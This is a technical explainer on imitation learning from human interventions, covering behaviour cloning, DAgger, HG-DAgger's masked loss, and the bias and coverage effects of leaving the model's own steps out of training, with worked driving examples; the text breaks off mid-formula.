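# Training on human intervention data: leaving the model's own actions out of the loss

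## Imitation learning and why people take over from a learned policy

Imitation learning methods build a controller from recorded examples of someone doing a task. The result is a policy, a function that takes what the system observes (a camera image, the joint angles of a robot arm, sometimes a stretch of history) and returns an action. Engineers use imitation learning when the right behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down, as in driving, flying small drones or handling objects with a robot arm.

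Policies trained this way make mistakes, so a person often watches them run and takes control when something goes wrong. Each period of human control is an intervention, and the moment it begins is the takeover. The recording then contains both human steps, where the person chose the action, and model steps, where the policy did. A common rule for training the next policy on that recording is to learn from the human steps and give the model steps no weight. Whether that rule is wise depends on why policies go wrong and what people can contribute when they intervene.

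### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the problem as ordinary prediction. An expert performs the task for N steps, and the recording pairs each observation sᵢ with the expert's action aᵢ. Training adjusts the policy π to make this loss small:

L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

This is the average squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. For policies that output probabilities over actions, the usual loss is the average of −log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), which is low when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an early example, a network called ALVINN that learned to steer a converted van from less than five minutes of a human driver's reactions.

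Suppose a careful driver records ten hours in the middle of the lane. The cloned policy steers just half a degree too far to the right, and the car ends up 30 centimetres off centre. Few images in the recording look like this, so the next prediction is a little worse and the car moves further over. A few seconds later it is beside the verge, where the driver never was, and nothing in the training data determines what the policy will do. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that an expert who always keeps near the centre never demonstrates how to get back from the side. This difference between the states in a policy's training data and the states it reaches when it acts is called covariate shift.

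*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a cloned driving model that was started near the edge of the road, steered too little and drifted off. The same model, trained by practice in simulation instead, slowed down and turned back into the lane. This is one illustrated case, not a measured rate. The paper gives the usual explanation for the failure, which is that expert driving logs rarely contain such states.

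A better driver can produce training data that cover fewer states. As Zhang and Cho (2016) explain in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a good driver avoids any state that tends to lead to a crash, and so reaches only a small set of states. Almost all the training data come from that set, and an imperfect policy soon leaves it.

More data of the same kind may not help either. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a linear controller on a person's laps in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Adding laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, their cloned controller kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from further back,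 so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed was to collect expert actions at the states the learner gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), runs like this:

1. Record the expert doing the task and clone a first policy from the recording.
2. Run a mixture of expert and learner. At each step, a weighted coin toss executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β.
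3. For every state visited, whoever acted there, record the action the expert would take.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole collection, lower β, and return to step 2.

β can follow any schedule whose average over the rounds shrinks towards zero. Dropping it to zero right after the first round often worked best in the experiments. The learner's actions then determine where the system goes, but the expert still provides all the training targets. In the kart game, with one lap of about 1,000 steps per round, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

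There is also a theoretical gain in how errors grow with the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at the states the expert visits. At worst, one wrong action leaves the system in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, with a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The mistake can happen at any of the T steps and affect up to T steps, so the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Ross and colleagues note that this bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow this way.

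For a policy whose error rate is ε *at the states it reaches itself*, the bound is uTε. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The proof goes through a chain of imagined runs in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the job. Neighbouring runs in the chain differ in one decision. A wrong decision costs at most u, the average chance of one is ε, and there are T of them to add up. With T = 600, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the first bound is 360 and the second is 3. (That comparison flatters DAgger somewhat, since an error rate of one in a thousand is harder to reach on the learner's messy states than on the expert's tidy ones.)

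The linear bound has conditions:

- The expert must be able to recover quickly from the learner's slips. If one slip ruins the whole run, u is as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.
- The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. A strongly convex loss secures this. Regularised linear controllers have one; neural networks in general do not.
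- Some policy in the class has to fit all the collected data well, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT.
- The expert's answers have to be right, including in states the expert would never have entered.

Later theory has complicated the contrast between quadratic and linear growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning can also achieve linear growth if it uses the log loss, the expert is deterministic, the policy shares its parameters across time steps, and the policy class contains the expert. Under those conditions, interaction with the expert brings no general improvement. But according to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), Rohatgi and colleagues found in 2025 that errors amplify again when the policy class does not contain the expert. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts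 labels per state instead of per trajectory, and proves that a variant of DAgger then beats cloning where mistakes are easy to recover from.

For robots, error may grow faster than quadratically with task length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when actions take continuous values, such as forces and angles, the error of a smooth, deterministic cloned policy can grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Expert data that cover the states widely enough avoid the problem, and in the paper's simulations it helped to have the policy commit to several actions at a time. DAgger's theoretical advantage therefore depends a good deal on the setting, but the practical complaint behind it, that expert data contain too few examples of recovery, still holds under all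 of these results.

### Why people make poor labellers

DAgger assumes an expert who can name the right action in any state. A planning algorithm can do this, and one served as the expert in the Mario experiments. People struggle to do it, partly because there are so many states to label. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate that a 30-second task with 20 control steps per second leaves a person 600 states to label for every run of the robot.

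The harder problem is that the labeller is not in control. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. Under DAgger with β at zero, the person's steering has no effect on the car. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) reports this problem in using DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. The pilot moved a joystick to indicate the correct turn while the learned policy flew. Without feedback, pilots could easily tell left from right but often turned too hard. They also reacted late when the drone suddenly swung towards a tree. The researchers added a line on the screen showing roughly where the current command would send the drone, and let pilots label recorded video at a third of its real speed.

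Letting the expert's actions through some of the time may not fix this. When β is above zero, control switches randomly between the expert and the policy, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that the person experiences this as lag in the controls. People respond to lag by steering differently, often overcorrecting, and those distorted actions become training data.

The most direct evidence comes from *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), a small study in which ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Every policy began with 20 demonstrations by remote control. Adding 40 more demonstrations gave a success rate of about 60%, while adding 40 of the robot's own runs, labelled afterwards from half-speed video, gave about 40%. At the researchers'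 request, five of the students then labelled runs they had driven themselves. Their labels matched their earlier controls poorly, with a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement.

The evidence comes from only ten people and one task, and bad labels may not explain the whole gap. The robot's own runs also reached states that required complicated manoeuvres, which are harder to learn even from perfect labels. Still, the correlation between a person's labels and the same person's driving was 0.22, which is low enough to concern anyone who plans to train on the labels.

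### Who decides when to switch

If people act better than they annotate, it makes sense to let them act. In human-gated control, the person watches the policy run and decides when to take over and when to hand back control. HG-DAgger works this way, as does the system that Mandlekar and colleagues built, in which a remote operator holds down a smartphone button and moves the phone to move the robot's arm. The drone pilots also had a version of this, since they could take over to prevent a crash.

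The drawback is that somebody has to watch the whole time, which becomes impractical with one person and a fleet of robots. Robot-gated control moves the decision into software, which requests a person's help when some measured quantity crosses a threshold. The best-known methods differ mainly in that quantity:

- SafeDAgger, by Zhang and Cho, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's action will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount, and hands over control when it predicts so.
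- LazyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, introduced to reduce the cost of constant switching, returns control only once learner and human agree more closely than a second, stricter threshold, so that interventions are fewer and longer.
- ThriftyDAgger, from Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, requests help in states that are unfamiliar or where the estimated chance of finishing the task is low, and sets its thresholds to fit a budget of interventions that the supervisor chooses.

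### What an intervention record contains

Both kinds of gating produce the same kind of record. Here is an invented example for the drifting car, with steps about half a second apart and the state reduced to the car's distance from the lane centre.

| Step | State | Action (steering) | Chosen by | Intervention flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on centre | straight | policy | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 m right | 1° right | policy | 0 |
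| 3 | 0.6 m right | 1° right | policy | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 m right | straight | policy | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 m right | 8° left | human | 1 |
| 6 | 1.1 m right | 5° left | human | 1 |
| 7 | 0.4 m right | 3° right | human | 1 |
| 8 | on centre | straight | policy | 0 |

The takeover comes at step 5. Steps 2 to 4, the model's steps just before it, are the pre-intervention steps, and people usually presume the mistake lies there. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend recording who had control and marking the segments before, during and after each intervention. Without those labels, nobody can treat the segments differently later.

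At steps 2 and 3 the policy steers right although the car is already right of centre. A new policy that copies those steps will learn the drift. This is label bias, a systematic error in the actions a policy is taught to copy. It can weaken the corrections the new policy learns from the human. At steps 4 and 6 the offset is the same, but the policy went straight and the human steered 5° left. If the two states look alike to the new policy, training with squared error pulls it towards the average, 2.5° left, which is half the human's correction.

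Human steps can also carry label bias. For example, 8° may have been an overreaction. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that the corrections people made while supervising a simulated robot were often suboptimal.

Selection bias is the distortion caused by humans choosing which states receive a human action. In the table, two of the three human actions are left turns only because the person stepped in at the right-hand edge. The timing of takeovers is not random either. Teegavarapu and colleagues model the supervisor as a gating function that determines when to intervene and a correction policy that determines what to do. In their data, people took over after progress had stalled for a while, not in response to a single poor action. Human actions will therefore tend to cluster in states where things have already been going badly.

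Coverage is the range of states the policy will visit for which the training data contain a usable action. The table records the car 0.2 metres right of centre at step 2, but the action stored there is bad, so that state is not really covered. Steps 1 and 8 are also model steps, but their actions are good. Losing those two rows leaves a gap in coverage unless the earlier demonstrations contain plenty of driving on the centre line.

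The last distinction is between recovering from a bad state and avoiding it. Steps 5 to 7 demonstrate recovery by taking the car from the verge back towards the middle of the lane. Avoidance would have meant steering slightly left at step 2, when the car was 20 centimetres off centre, but no row of the table contains that action.

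## How the masked loss is computed and why it was adopted

In the drifting car's eight-step record, the human steered during steps 5 to 7, and HG-DAgger would train only on those steps. Kelly and colleagues proposed the method for driving in 2018, and robotics papers and software from 2026 still use its name to mean training on human steps alone.

### The HG-DAgger algorithm

HG-DAgger begins with a permitted set P, the states that the human supervisor considers safe. Nobody writes P down. It exists in the supervisor's judgement, and other people can only infer it from the takeovers. A gating function g marks which side of the boundary the system is on: g(x) = 1 when state x lies outside P, and g(x) = 0 when it lies inside. In round i the system then executes

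πᵢ(xₜ) = g(xₜ) · π_H(xₜ) + (1 − g(xₜ)) · π_N(oₜ)

Here π_H is the human and π_N is the current learned policy, which Kelly and colleagues call the novice. Since g is either 0 or 1, one of the two always has full control. The human reacts to the full state xₜ, while the novice gets only an observation oₜ of it. A driver may brake for something missing from the novice's inputs, and the braking will then look arbitrary in the training data.

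The new data from round i are the pairs recorded while the human had control:

Dᵢ = { (oₜ, π_H(xₜ)) : g(xₜ) = 1 }

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The human performs the task from start to finish several times, and a first policy learns from these demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. The policy runs under human-gated control. When the human judges that the system has left P, they bring it back to a safe and stable state before returning control.
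3. The system records observations and actions for training only during those stretches of human control.
4. After a set number of runs, the new pairs join all the earlier data, including the first demonstrations. The next policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

The method depends on a person noticing danger in time. Kelly and colleagues say it does not suit tasks where the human cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it.

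### The loss

The masked loss is a weighted average over all recorded steps:

L(π) = Σₜ mₜ · ℓ(π(oₜ), aₜ) / Σₜ mₜ

The weight mₜ is 1 for a human step and 0 for a model step. Every step of the original demonstrations counts as a human step. The term ℓ is the imitation loss for one step, such as the squared error, and the denominator is the number of human steps.

Suppose the policy in the drifting-car example currently steers 1° left at steps 5, 6 and 7, where the human steered 8° left, 5° left and 3° right. The errors are 7°, 4° and 4°, their squares add up to 81, and the masked loss is 81/3 = 27. Dividing by all eight steps would give about 10, but the size of each update would then depend on how many model steps were in the batch, which is unrelated to how badly the policy fits the human.

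A weight of 0 leaves an action out of the loss without penalizing it, so nothing in this loss discourages the policy from steering right at step 2. If the demonstrations contain similar states with better steering, the new policy can learn from those. Otherwise it may well repeat what it did before, especially if training continues from the old policy's weights. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), a study of correcting mobile robots, restarts training from the same initial weights in every round. This is done to keep the rounds consistent, but it also prevents the last policy's behavior from carrying over through its weights.

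### Reasons for leaving the model's actions out

Unlike in DAgger, the person only watches while the model acts and doesn't label its steps, so the only action recorded at those steps is the policy's own. Using that action as a target trains the policy on its own output. This teaches the policy little that is new when the output was good, though the rehearsal may keep it from forgetting, and it causes label bias when the output was bad, as at steps 2 and 3.

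In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) left the model's own segments out of training for two physical robot-arm tasks because including them lowered performance. In simulation, they had trained on both these segments and the corrections, using Intervention Weighted Regression, which gives interventions a larger share of the training samples. They suspect that the policy's unassisted runs were worse on the real robot than in simulation. They don't report the size of the drop, so the result is useful practical experience but not a controlled comparison.

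Kelly and colleagues themselves justify HG-DAgger mostly by the quality of the human's actions. They assume that people give better labels when they have uninterrupted control for a while. They mention the lag that drivers feel under DAgger's random switching, and add that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is stable alone. Pilots who sense that they have lost some control over an aircraft tend to overcorrect, which makes matters worse. Raising DAgger's β gives the human more control, but it also keeps the system nearer to the states an expert would visit anyway, and at β = 1 the method is behaviour cloning.

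This is a good argument for letting the human decide when to switch control, but it has much less bearing on what to do with the model's steps afterwards. As Gao and colleagues note, who takes control and how much weight each sample gets are separate choices, so an engineer could use human gating and still train on every step.

There is also some evidence against the assumption itself. In Smith and colleagues' method, the robot executes a mixture of the human's command and the policy's command during an intervention, and that mixture is the training target. On the two physical tasks, policies trained this way had success rates at least 30 percentage points higher than policies trained with HG-DAgger, where the human had full control. However, the demonstrators were two of the paper's authors, and each success rate comes from 20 runs. With data from 14 novice users, the gains were smaller,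 but mixing the commands still gave better results in three of four conditions. Full human control may therefore be better than random switching but not the best available way to collect corrections.

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) raises the further concern that a long stretch of human control may take the system far from the states the policy reaches by itself. The labels then become more like ordinary demonstrations. The paper acknowledges, however, that human-gated methods have tended to work well in practice.

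### The driving experiment

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with stationary cars roughly every 30 metres, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy had to steer a car around them without leaving the road. It received seven numbers: the moving car's distance from the median, its orientation and speed, its distances to both edges of its lane, and its distance to the next obstacle in each lane. It returned a steering angle and a speed.

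They compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning. All three started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human-labelled steps, then received 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger received fewer in the last round because its policy rarely needed help by then. For DAgger, β began at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, so in the fifth round it was about 0.44 and the human's choice still controlled the car on nearly half the steps. Ross and colleagues had often got their best results by dropping β to zero after the first round, so DAgger may have performed below its best here.

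The simulated tests used the same eight obstacle layouts for every policy. As the number of labels grew, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues hypothesize that as β fell, the novice had control more of the time, the human driver began to feel lag in the controls, and the labels got worse.

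This remains a guess because they did not measure label quality, but the schedule is consistent with it. If control is assigned independently at each step, it switches between neighbouring steps with probability 2β(1 − β). That probability nearly doubled over the experiment, from about 26% in the first round to 49% in the fifth.

The simulation also showed that takeovers contain information about the model, even when the model's actions stay out of the loss. The novice was an ensemble of several networks trained for the same job, and the spread of their outputs measured its doubt. Kelly and colleagues logged the doubt at each takeover and used the average of the last quarter of the log as a danger threshold. Runs that started below the threshold had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 for runs that started above it.

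For the physical test, a human driver used an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals to control a real car among simulated obstacles, with a safety driver on board. Turning the wheel took control from the policy, and pressing a button gave it back. Each method's policy then drove the same five obstacle layouts:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Collisions per km | Departures per km | Difference from human steering |
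|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.97 | 5.84 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column is a statistical distance between the policy's and the human's distributions of steering angles, so a lower value means they are more alike. The counts and rates imply only about a kilometre of driving for each of the first two methods, and HG-DAgger had only one fewer collision and one fewer road departure than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the method deserves more testing on real vehicles.

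These results don't test the mask, because all three methods, including DAgger, train only on human actions. The methods differ in who has control and which states receive a human label. Testing the mask would require training two policies on the runs collected with HG-DAgger, one with the novice's steps in the loss and one without. Kelly and colleagues did not do this, so their results support human-gated collection but don't show whether the mask helps.

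### Predicted action sequences that cross a switch

Kelly and colleagues' formulas assume one action per observation. Many current robot policies instead predict a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. A chunk that begins during an intervention may end after the policy is back in control, and it isn't obvious whether to count the chunk as human data.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of up to 96 robots by a team from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, has a strict rule for this. The team uses HG-DAgger to prepare the policies that its main method later improves. A chunk starting at step t is eligible only if this product equals 1:

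χₜ = mₜ · mₜ₊₁ · … · mₜ₊H₋₁

A single model action in a chunk makes the product 0 and excludes the whole chunk. The chunk length H is typically 30 steps, or one second. At that length, a two-second intervention of 60 steps has 31 eligible starting points, and a half-second intervention has none unless the episode ends during it. This rule removes short corrections from the training data, even when a quick nudge was all the robot needed.

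Ai and colleagues require only the first step of the chunk to be human. Some of their policies are diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence, and these predict 16 actions at a time. In a 60-step intervention followed by more autonomous driving, the last 15 starting points have some model actions among their targets. The mask therefore leaves some model actions in the loss, 120 of 960 target actions, or 12.5%. These come from just after the human returned control, when the state was presumably good, so they are probably less harmful than the ones just before the takeover.

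### The first moments after a takeover

The first human actions in an intervention are often poor examples, because the person may hesitate or jerk the controls while getting a feel for the robot's position. The fleet team therefore discards the first few chunk starts in each intervention. However, those starts are the human data closest to the mistake. People often take over late already, and the cut removes a little more of the recovery.

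Better hardware can reduce the problem. Ai and colleagues use motorised control arms that follow the policy's commands while the person is only watching, so the controls are already roughly in position when the person takes over. On their two-armed mobile robot, the command also shifts from the policy's to the human's over two seconds. The record stores the executed commands and marks these steps as human, although the policy partly determined the first of them.

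The fleet team also filters samples by their loss. In its training batches, roughly 5–10% of samples had unusually high losses. For each batch, the team sets a cut-off at the larger of a chosen quantile of the losses and a fixed minimum, drops the samples above it, and averages the loss over the rest. *Learning from Fleet Experience* acknowledges that a high loss does not prove that the human's action was wrong. A correction that differs sharply from the policy's current behaviour also has a high loss, and such corrections are the main reason for collecting interventions.

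### Policies with memory

Some policies take several recent observations as input. Smith and colleagues' policies take two in simulation and three on the real robot, so on the real robot, the first human step after a takeover has two model steps in its history.

A mask can remove the model's own steps as targets while keeping them as inputs. Engineers usually want this because the deployed policy will also get into trouble through its own actions and will have them in its history when it needs to recover. If the model's steps are deleted from the record instead, the history before the first human step is missing or, if the remaining frames are joined together, jumps from the end of one intervention to the start of the next.

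The control software needs a matching rule while the robot is running. Ai and colleagues clear the diffusion policy's observation history and its pending actions at each takeover. Their larger pretrained policies read only the current observation, so they have no history to clear.

### Mixing in the original demonstrations

Interventions occur mostly in states where something has gone wrong, so examples of ordinary driving have to come from the original demonstrations. Current methods use those demonstrations at different points in training.

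Ai and colleagues sample demonstration steps and human intervention steps in proportion to their numbers, which is equivalent to pooling them as HG-DAgger does. Smith and colleagues draw half of their real-robot training samples from interventions and half from demonstrations. The fleet team trains on demonstrations first, then uses only intervention chunks as targets in the HG-DAgger stage, so the demonstrations affect the result of that stage only through the starting weights.

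The choice of sampling scheme can greatly change how much interventions count in the loss. If there are 90,000 demonstration steps and 5,000 human steps from a first round of interventions, proportional sampling gives the interventions about 5% of the loss, while an even split gives them 50% and counts each intervention step 18 times as much as a demonstration step. Both schemes give model steps a weight of 0, so a paper could describe either as training on human actions only. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, interventions made up about a sixth of the data after the first round and nearly half after the fifth.

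### What open-source libraries record

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot-learning library, gained a DAgger mode in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), the operator watches the policy, presses a key or pedal when it goes wrong, and corrects it by moving a second arm that the robot copies. The software tags each frame of the correction with an intervention flag.

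Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* explains that the default setting records only the human corrections and stores each one as a separate episode. The model's own steps are never saved, so they get a weight of 0 in the loss. This saves storage and makes it hard to train on the wrong frames by accident, but nobody can later try a small weight for the model's steps, examine the seconds before a takeover, or give a policy with memory its real history. Users who want those options have to turn on `record_autonomous`, which saves both kinds of frame.

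Even then, the flag does not mask anything by itself. An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* told users to record both the policy's segments and the human's, merge them with the original demonstrations, and fine-tune with the ordinary training command. The command in the guide has no option for masking the model's steps, so someone who followed it as written would have trained without masking, although the guide cites HG-DAgger as the source of its control loop.

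RLinf, another open-source library, controls this choice with an option called only_save_expert. RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka* sets it to true, so the software saves only the human's steps for training. The option is false in *DAgger for Embodied Policies*, but there the expert also relabels the steps that the learner executed, so the learner's states stay in the training data with the expert's actions as their targets.

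## What theory says about bias, coverage and recovery

An engineer who has saved both the model's and the human's steps can train on both. Basic probability shows how training on the model's actions would affect the next policy, and what is missing when a mask removes those actions from the loss.

### The pull towards the old policy

Take one state s that the old policy π₀ visited many times, and assume that the recorded actions there are a fair sample of its choices. A new policy π then has this average log loss on them:

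E[−log π(a | s)] = −Σₐ π₀(a | s) log π(a | s) = H(π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The entropy H(π₀) measures how random the old policy's choices were, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) is the average of log π₀(a | s) − log π(a | s) over the old policy's actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest at π = π₀, and its gradient there is zero. If training starts from the old policy's weights, the model steps at first contribute only sampling noise. Once the human steps have moved the policy, the model steps pull it back towards its old behaviour.

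That behaviour includes the mistakes. Suppose the old policy drove straight on 90% of its visits to s and drifted right on the other 10%. The divergence is 0.02 for a new policy that drifts 5% of the time and 0.14 for one that drifts 1% of the time. A policy that never drifts has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to actions in the data. If human steps make up a share h of the data at s, the log loss is lowest at the mixture (1 − h)π₀ + hπ_H. With h = 0.2 and a human who never drifts, the drift rate falls only from 10% to 8%.

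For a deterministic policy and squared error, the loss on the model's own steps is (π(s) − π₀(s))². This loss also has its minimum at π = π₀, and its gradient is also zero there.

The pull can also be useful. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy trained without its own steps can change a great deal between rounds and start making a new set of mistakes, for which no corrections exist yet. With its own steps in the loss, it keeps returning to the states where the human has already shown what to do. (They also derive their weighting from expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between improving the data and improving the policy.)

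### Filtered data, older policies and fresh weights

The gradient is zero only if the model's steps are a fair sample of the starting policy, π₀. If an engineer keeps only successful runs, the data contain action a in state s in proportion to π₀(a | s) · P(success | s, a), and the gradient at π₀ points towards actions that succeed more often than average. For example, if the policy drifts on 30% of visits to a state, and unassisted runs succeed 20% of the time after a drift and 90% otherwise, only about 9% of the visits in successful runs contain a drift.

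Human rescues remove most of this benefit. If the supervisor saves nearly every run, so that the two success rates become 95% and 98%, the filtered data still contain a drift on 29% of visits. Filtering by outcome is therefore much more useful for runs the policy finished by itself.

A supervisor can also filter individual actions. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) models the decision to take over as depending on the state, the action the agent is about to take and the action the human would take. The agent actions left in the data are then ones the human accepted, so copying them is fairly safe. But if the human reacts only after, say, a car has drifted, the bad actions stay in the data.

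Pooling several rounds causes a different problem, because the model steps then come from several old policies. Training on these steps pulls the new policy towards the average of the old ones, weighted by how often each visited s. Suppose the right action in s is −10° (10° to the left), the first policy steered 0°, the second had improved to −4°, and both visited s equally often. Under squared error, their steps pull the new policy towards −2°, which would undo half of the improvement.

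Retraining from fresh weights doesn't change the minimum of the loss, but the new network doesn't start with the old policy's behaviour. It has to learn that behaviour, good and bad, from the model steps. Masking those steps removes the influence of the old policy's mistakes, but also of anything it did well in states that the demonstrations and interventions don't cover.

### One state under three weightings

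Consider a drifting state with 80 model steps that steer 0° and 20 human steps that steer −10°. Under squared error, the best single action is the weighted average of the recorded ones. If each human step counts w times as much as a model step, the average is

(80 · 0° + 20w · (−10°)) / (80 + 20w)

| Training | Weight of a model step | Weight of a human step | Learned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 1 | 1 | −2° |
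| Equal total weight for the two groups | 1 | 4 | −5° |
| Masked | 0 | 1 | −10° |

The influence of the model steps is hard to remove by reweighting alone, since reaching −9° takes w = 36. Giving the two groups equal total weight produces −5° only if they are balanced within this state. If they are balanced over a whole dataset in which 5% of the steps are human, each human step counts 19 times as much as a model step, and the result here is −8.3°.

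A policy that outputs probabilities can represent both angles instead of averaging them. If it were flexible enough and trained without masking, it would learn to steer 0° four times out of five and −10° otherwise.

Unmasked training can still reach the human's action over several rounds, because the model's own steps improve in later rounds. Suppose 20% of the steps in this state are human in every round. If each policy trains only on the latest round, the gap to −10° shrinks by a fifth each time, and after ten rounds the policy steers −8.9°. If each policy trains on the data from all rounds so far, the early mistakes stay in the data, and after ten rounds the policy steers only −4.6°. In practice, progress would probably be slower still, since people step in less often as the policy improves.

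Masked training removes the bias that comes from the policy's labels but keeps all of the bias in the human's. It reaches −10° in one round, which is an advantage only if the human was right. If the human overreacted and the best action was −6°, masked training is off by 4°, unmasked training is off by 4° in the other direction, and equal weighting is off by 1°.

### States without human steps

The masked loss has no term for states with no human steps. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for every state, the entries for those states would keep their starting values. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so fitting the human steps elsewhere also changes what the policy does in those states, and the loss does not constrain that change.

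The drifting car's eight-step record shows this on a small scale. Suppose the policy is a straight line that turns the car's distance from the lane centre into a steering angle, and there are no earlier demonstrations. Fitting the line by least squares gives these results:

| Steps in the loss | Action on centre | Action at 0.6 m right | Action at 1.5 m right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps 5–7 (masked) | 6.8° right | 0.7° right | 8.4° left |
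| Steps 5–7 and model steps 1 and 8 | 1.4° right | 2.0° left | 7.1° left |
| All eight (unmasked) | 1.9° right | 0.9° left | 5.2° left |

The masked fit steers close to the human's 8° left at the verge, but it turns a centred car sharply to the right. Adding the two good model steps nearly removes this error. Adding the bad steps as well weakens the correction at the verge by about two degrees.

A straight line is far more rigid than a neural network, but the example shows that fine-tuning on interventions alone can fail badly when no other data covers ordinary driving.

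### The masked state distribution

The rule that Kelly and colleagues use to collect data determines which states the masked loss covers. Let d(s) be the share of all recorded steps that the human-gated system spends in state s, and g(s) the probability that the human is in control there. The human steps then have the distribution

d_M(s) = d(s) g(s) / Σ d(s′) g(s′)

This is the distribution of visited states conditional on human control. The denominator is the overall share of human steps. In Kelly and colleagues' formula g is 0 or 1, but a probability is more realistic because the same state can occur under either controller. For example, a driver who has taken over usually keeps control through some safe states on the way back. Teegavarapu and colleagues use one probability for the start of a takeover when the estimated value of the situation has risen by less than a set amount over the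 last k steps, and another when it has risen by more. Two cars in the same place can then have different chances of a takeover because one has been stuck for a while.

Here are some invented figures for 1,000 steps of lane keeping, where the demonstrations never leave the centre:

| State | Who acted | Share of recorded steps | Share of human steps | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
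| On centre | policy | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Drifting outwards | policy | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| At the verge | human | 1.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Heading back | human | 2.5% | 62.5% | 0% |

If the next policy fits all the human data perfectly, it will drive well on the centre line and recover well from the verge. But the masked data don't constrain it during the outward drift, which is when the mistake happens. If it drifts as often as before, it will spend 6% of its time drifting outward.

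Over several rounds, the states in the pooled human data may become a worse match for the states the policy visits. Early policies are worse and cause more takeovers than later ones, so most of the human steps come from states that the early policies reached. The final policy may rarely visit those states.

Conditioning on human control can also distort the mix of actions in the training data if the person sees something the policy doesn't. Suppose a car passes the same junction 1,000 times. On 20 passes, the driver sees a pedestrian outside the camera's view, takes over and brakes. Every human step from these runs is then a braking step, although braking is right on only 2% of passes. Adding 50 demonstration passes, one of them with a braking step, would lower the share to 21 out of 70, or 30%. A policy trained on this mixture would often brake when no pedestrian is there. Unmasked training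 would give 2%, because it would also count the 980 passes without a takeover. The policy would then brake at the right frequency, though it still couldn't tell which passes need braking.

### Why DAgger's guarantee does not carry over

DAgger's linear bound uses ε, the policy's error rate at the states it reaches itself, whereas masked training measures the error rate on demonstrations and human steps. The error rate on the policy's own states is at most the training error rate multiplied by the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the policy visits a state to how often it appears in the training data. For the outward drift in the table, that ratio is 6% divided by zero, so the inequality puts no limit on the policy's error rate.

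Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) acknowledge in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* that learning from interventions is not strictly DAgger, because the human supplies expert actions only in states where they predict a failure.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, take a more optimistic view. They say that human gating changes the distribution of states but leaves the essential idea and the regret bound the same. Their bound for DAgger-style methods is

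V* − V^π ≤ (V* − V^H) + δε / (1 − γ)

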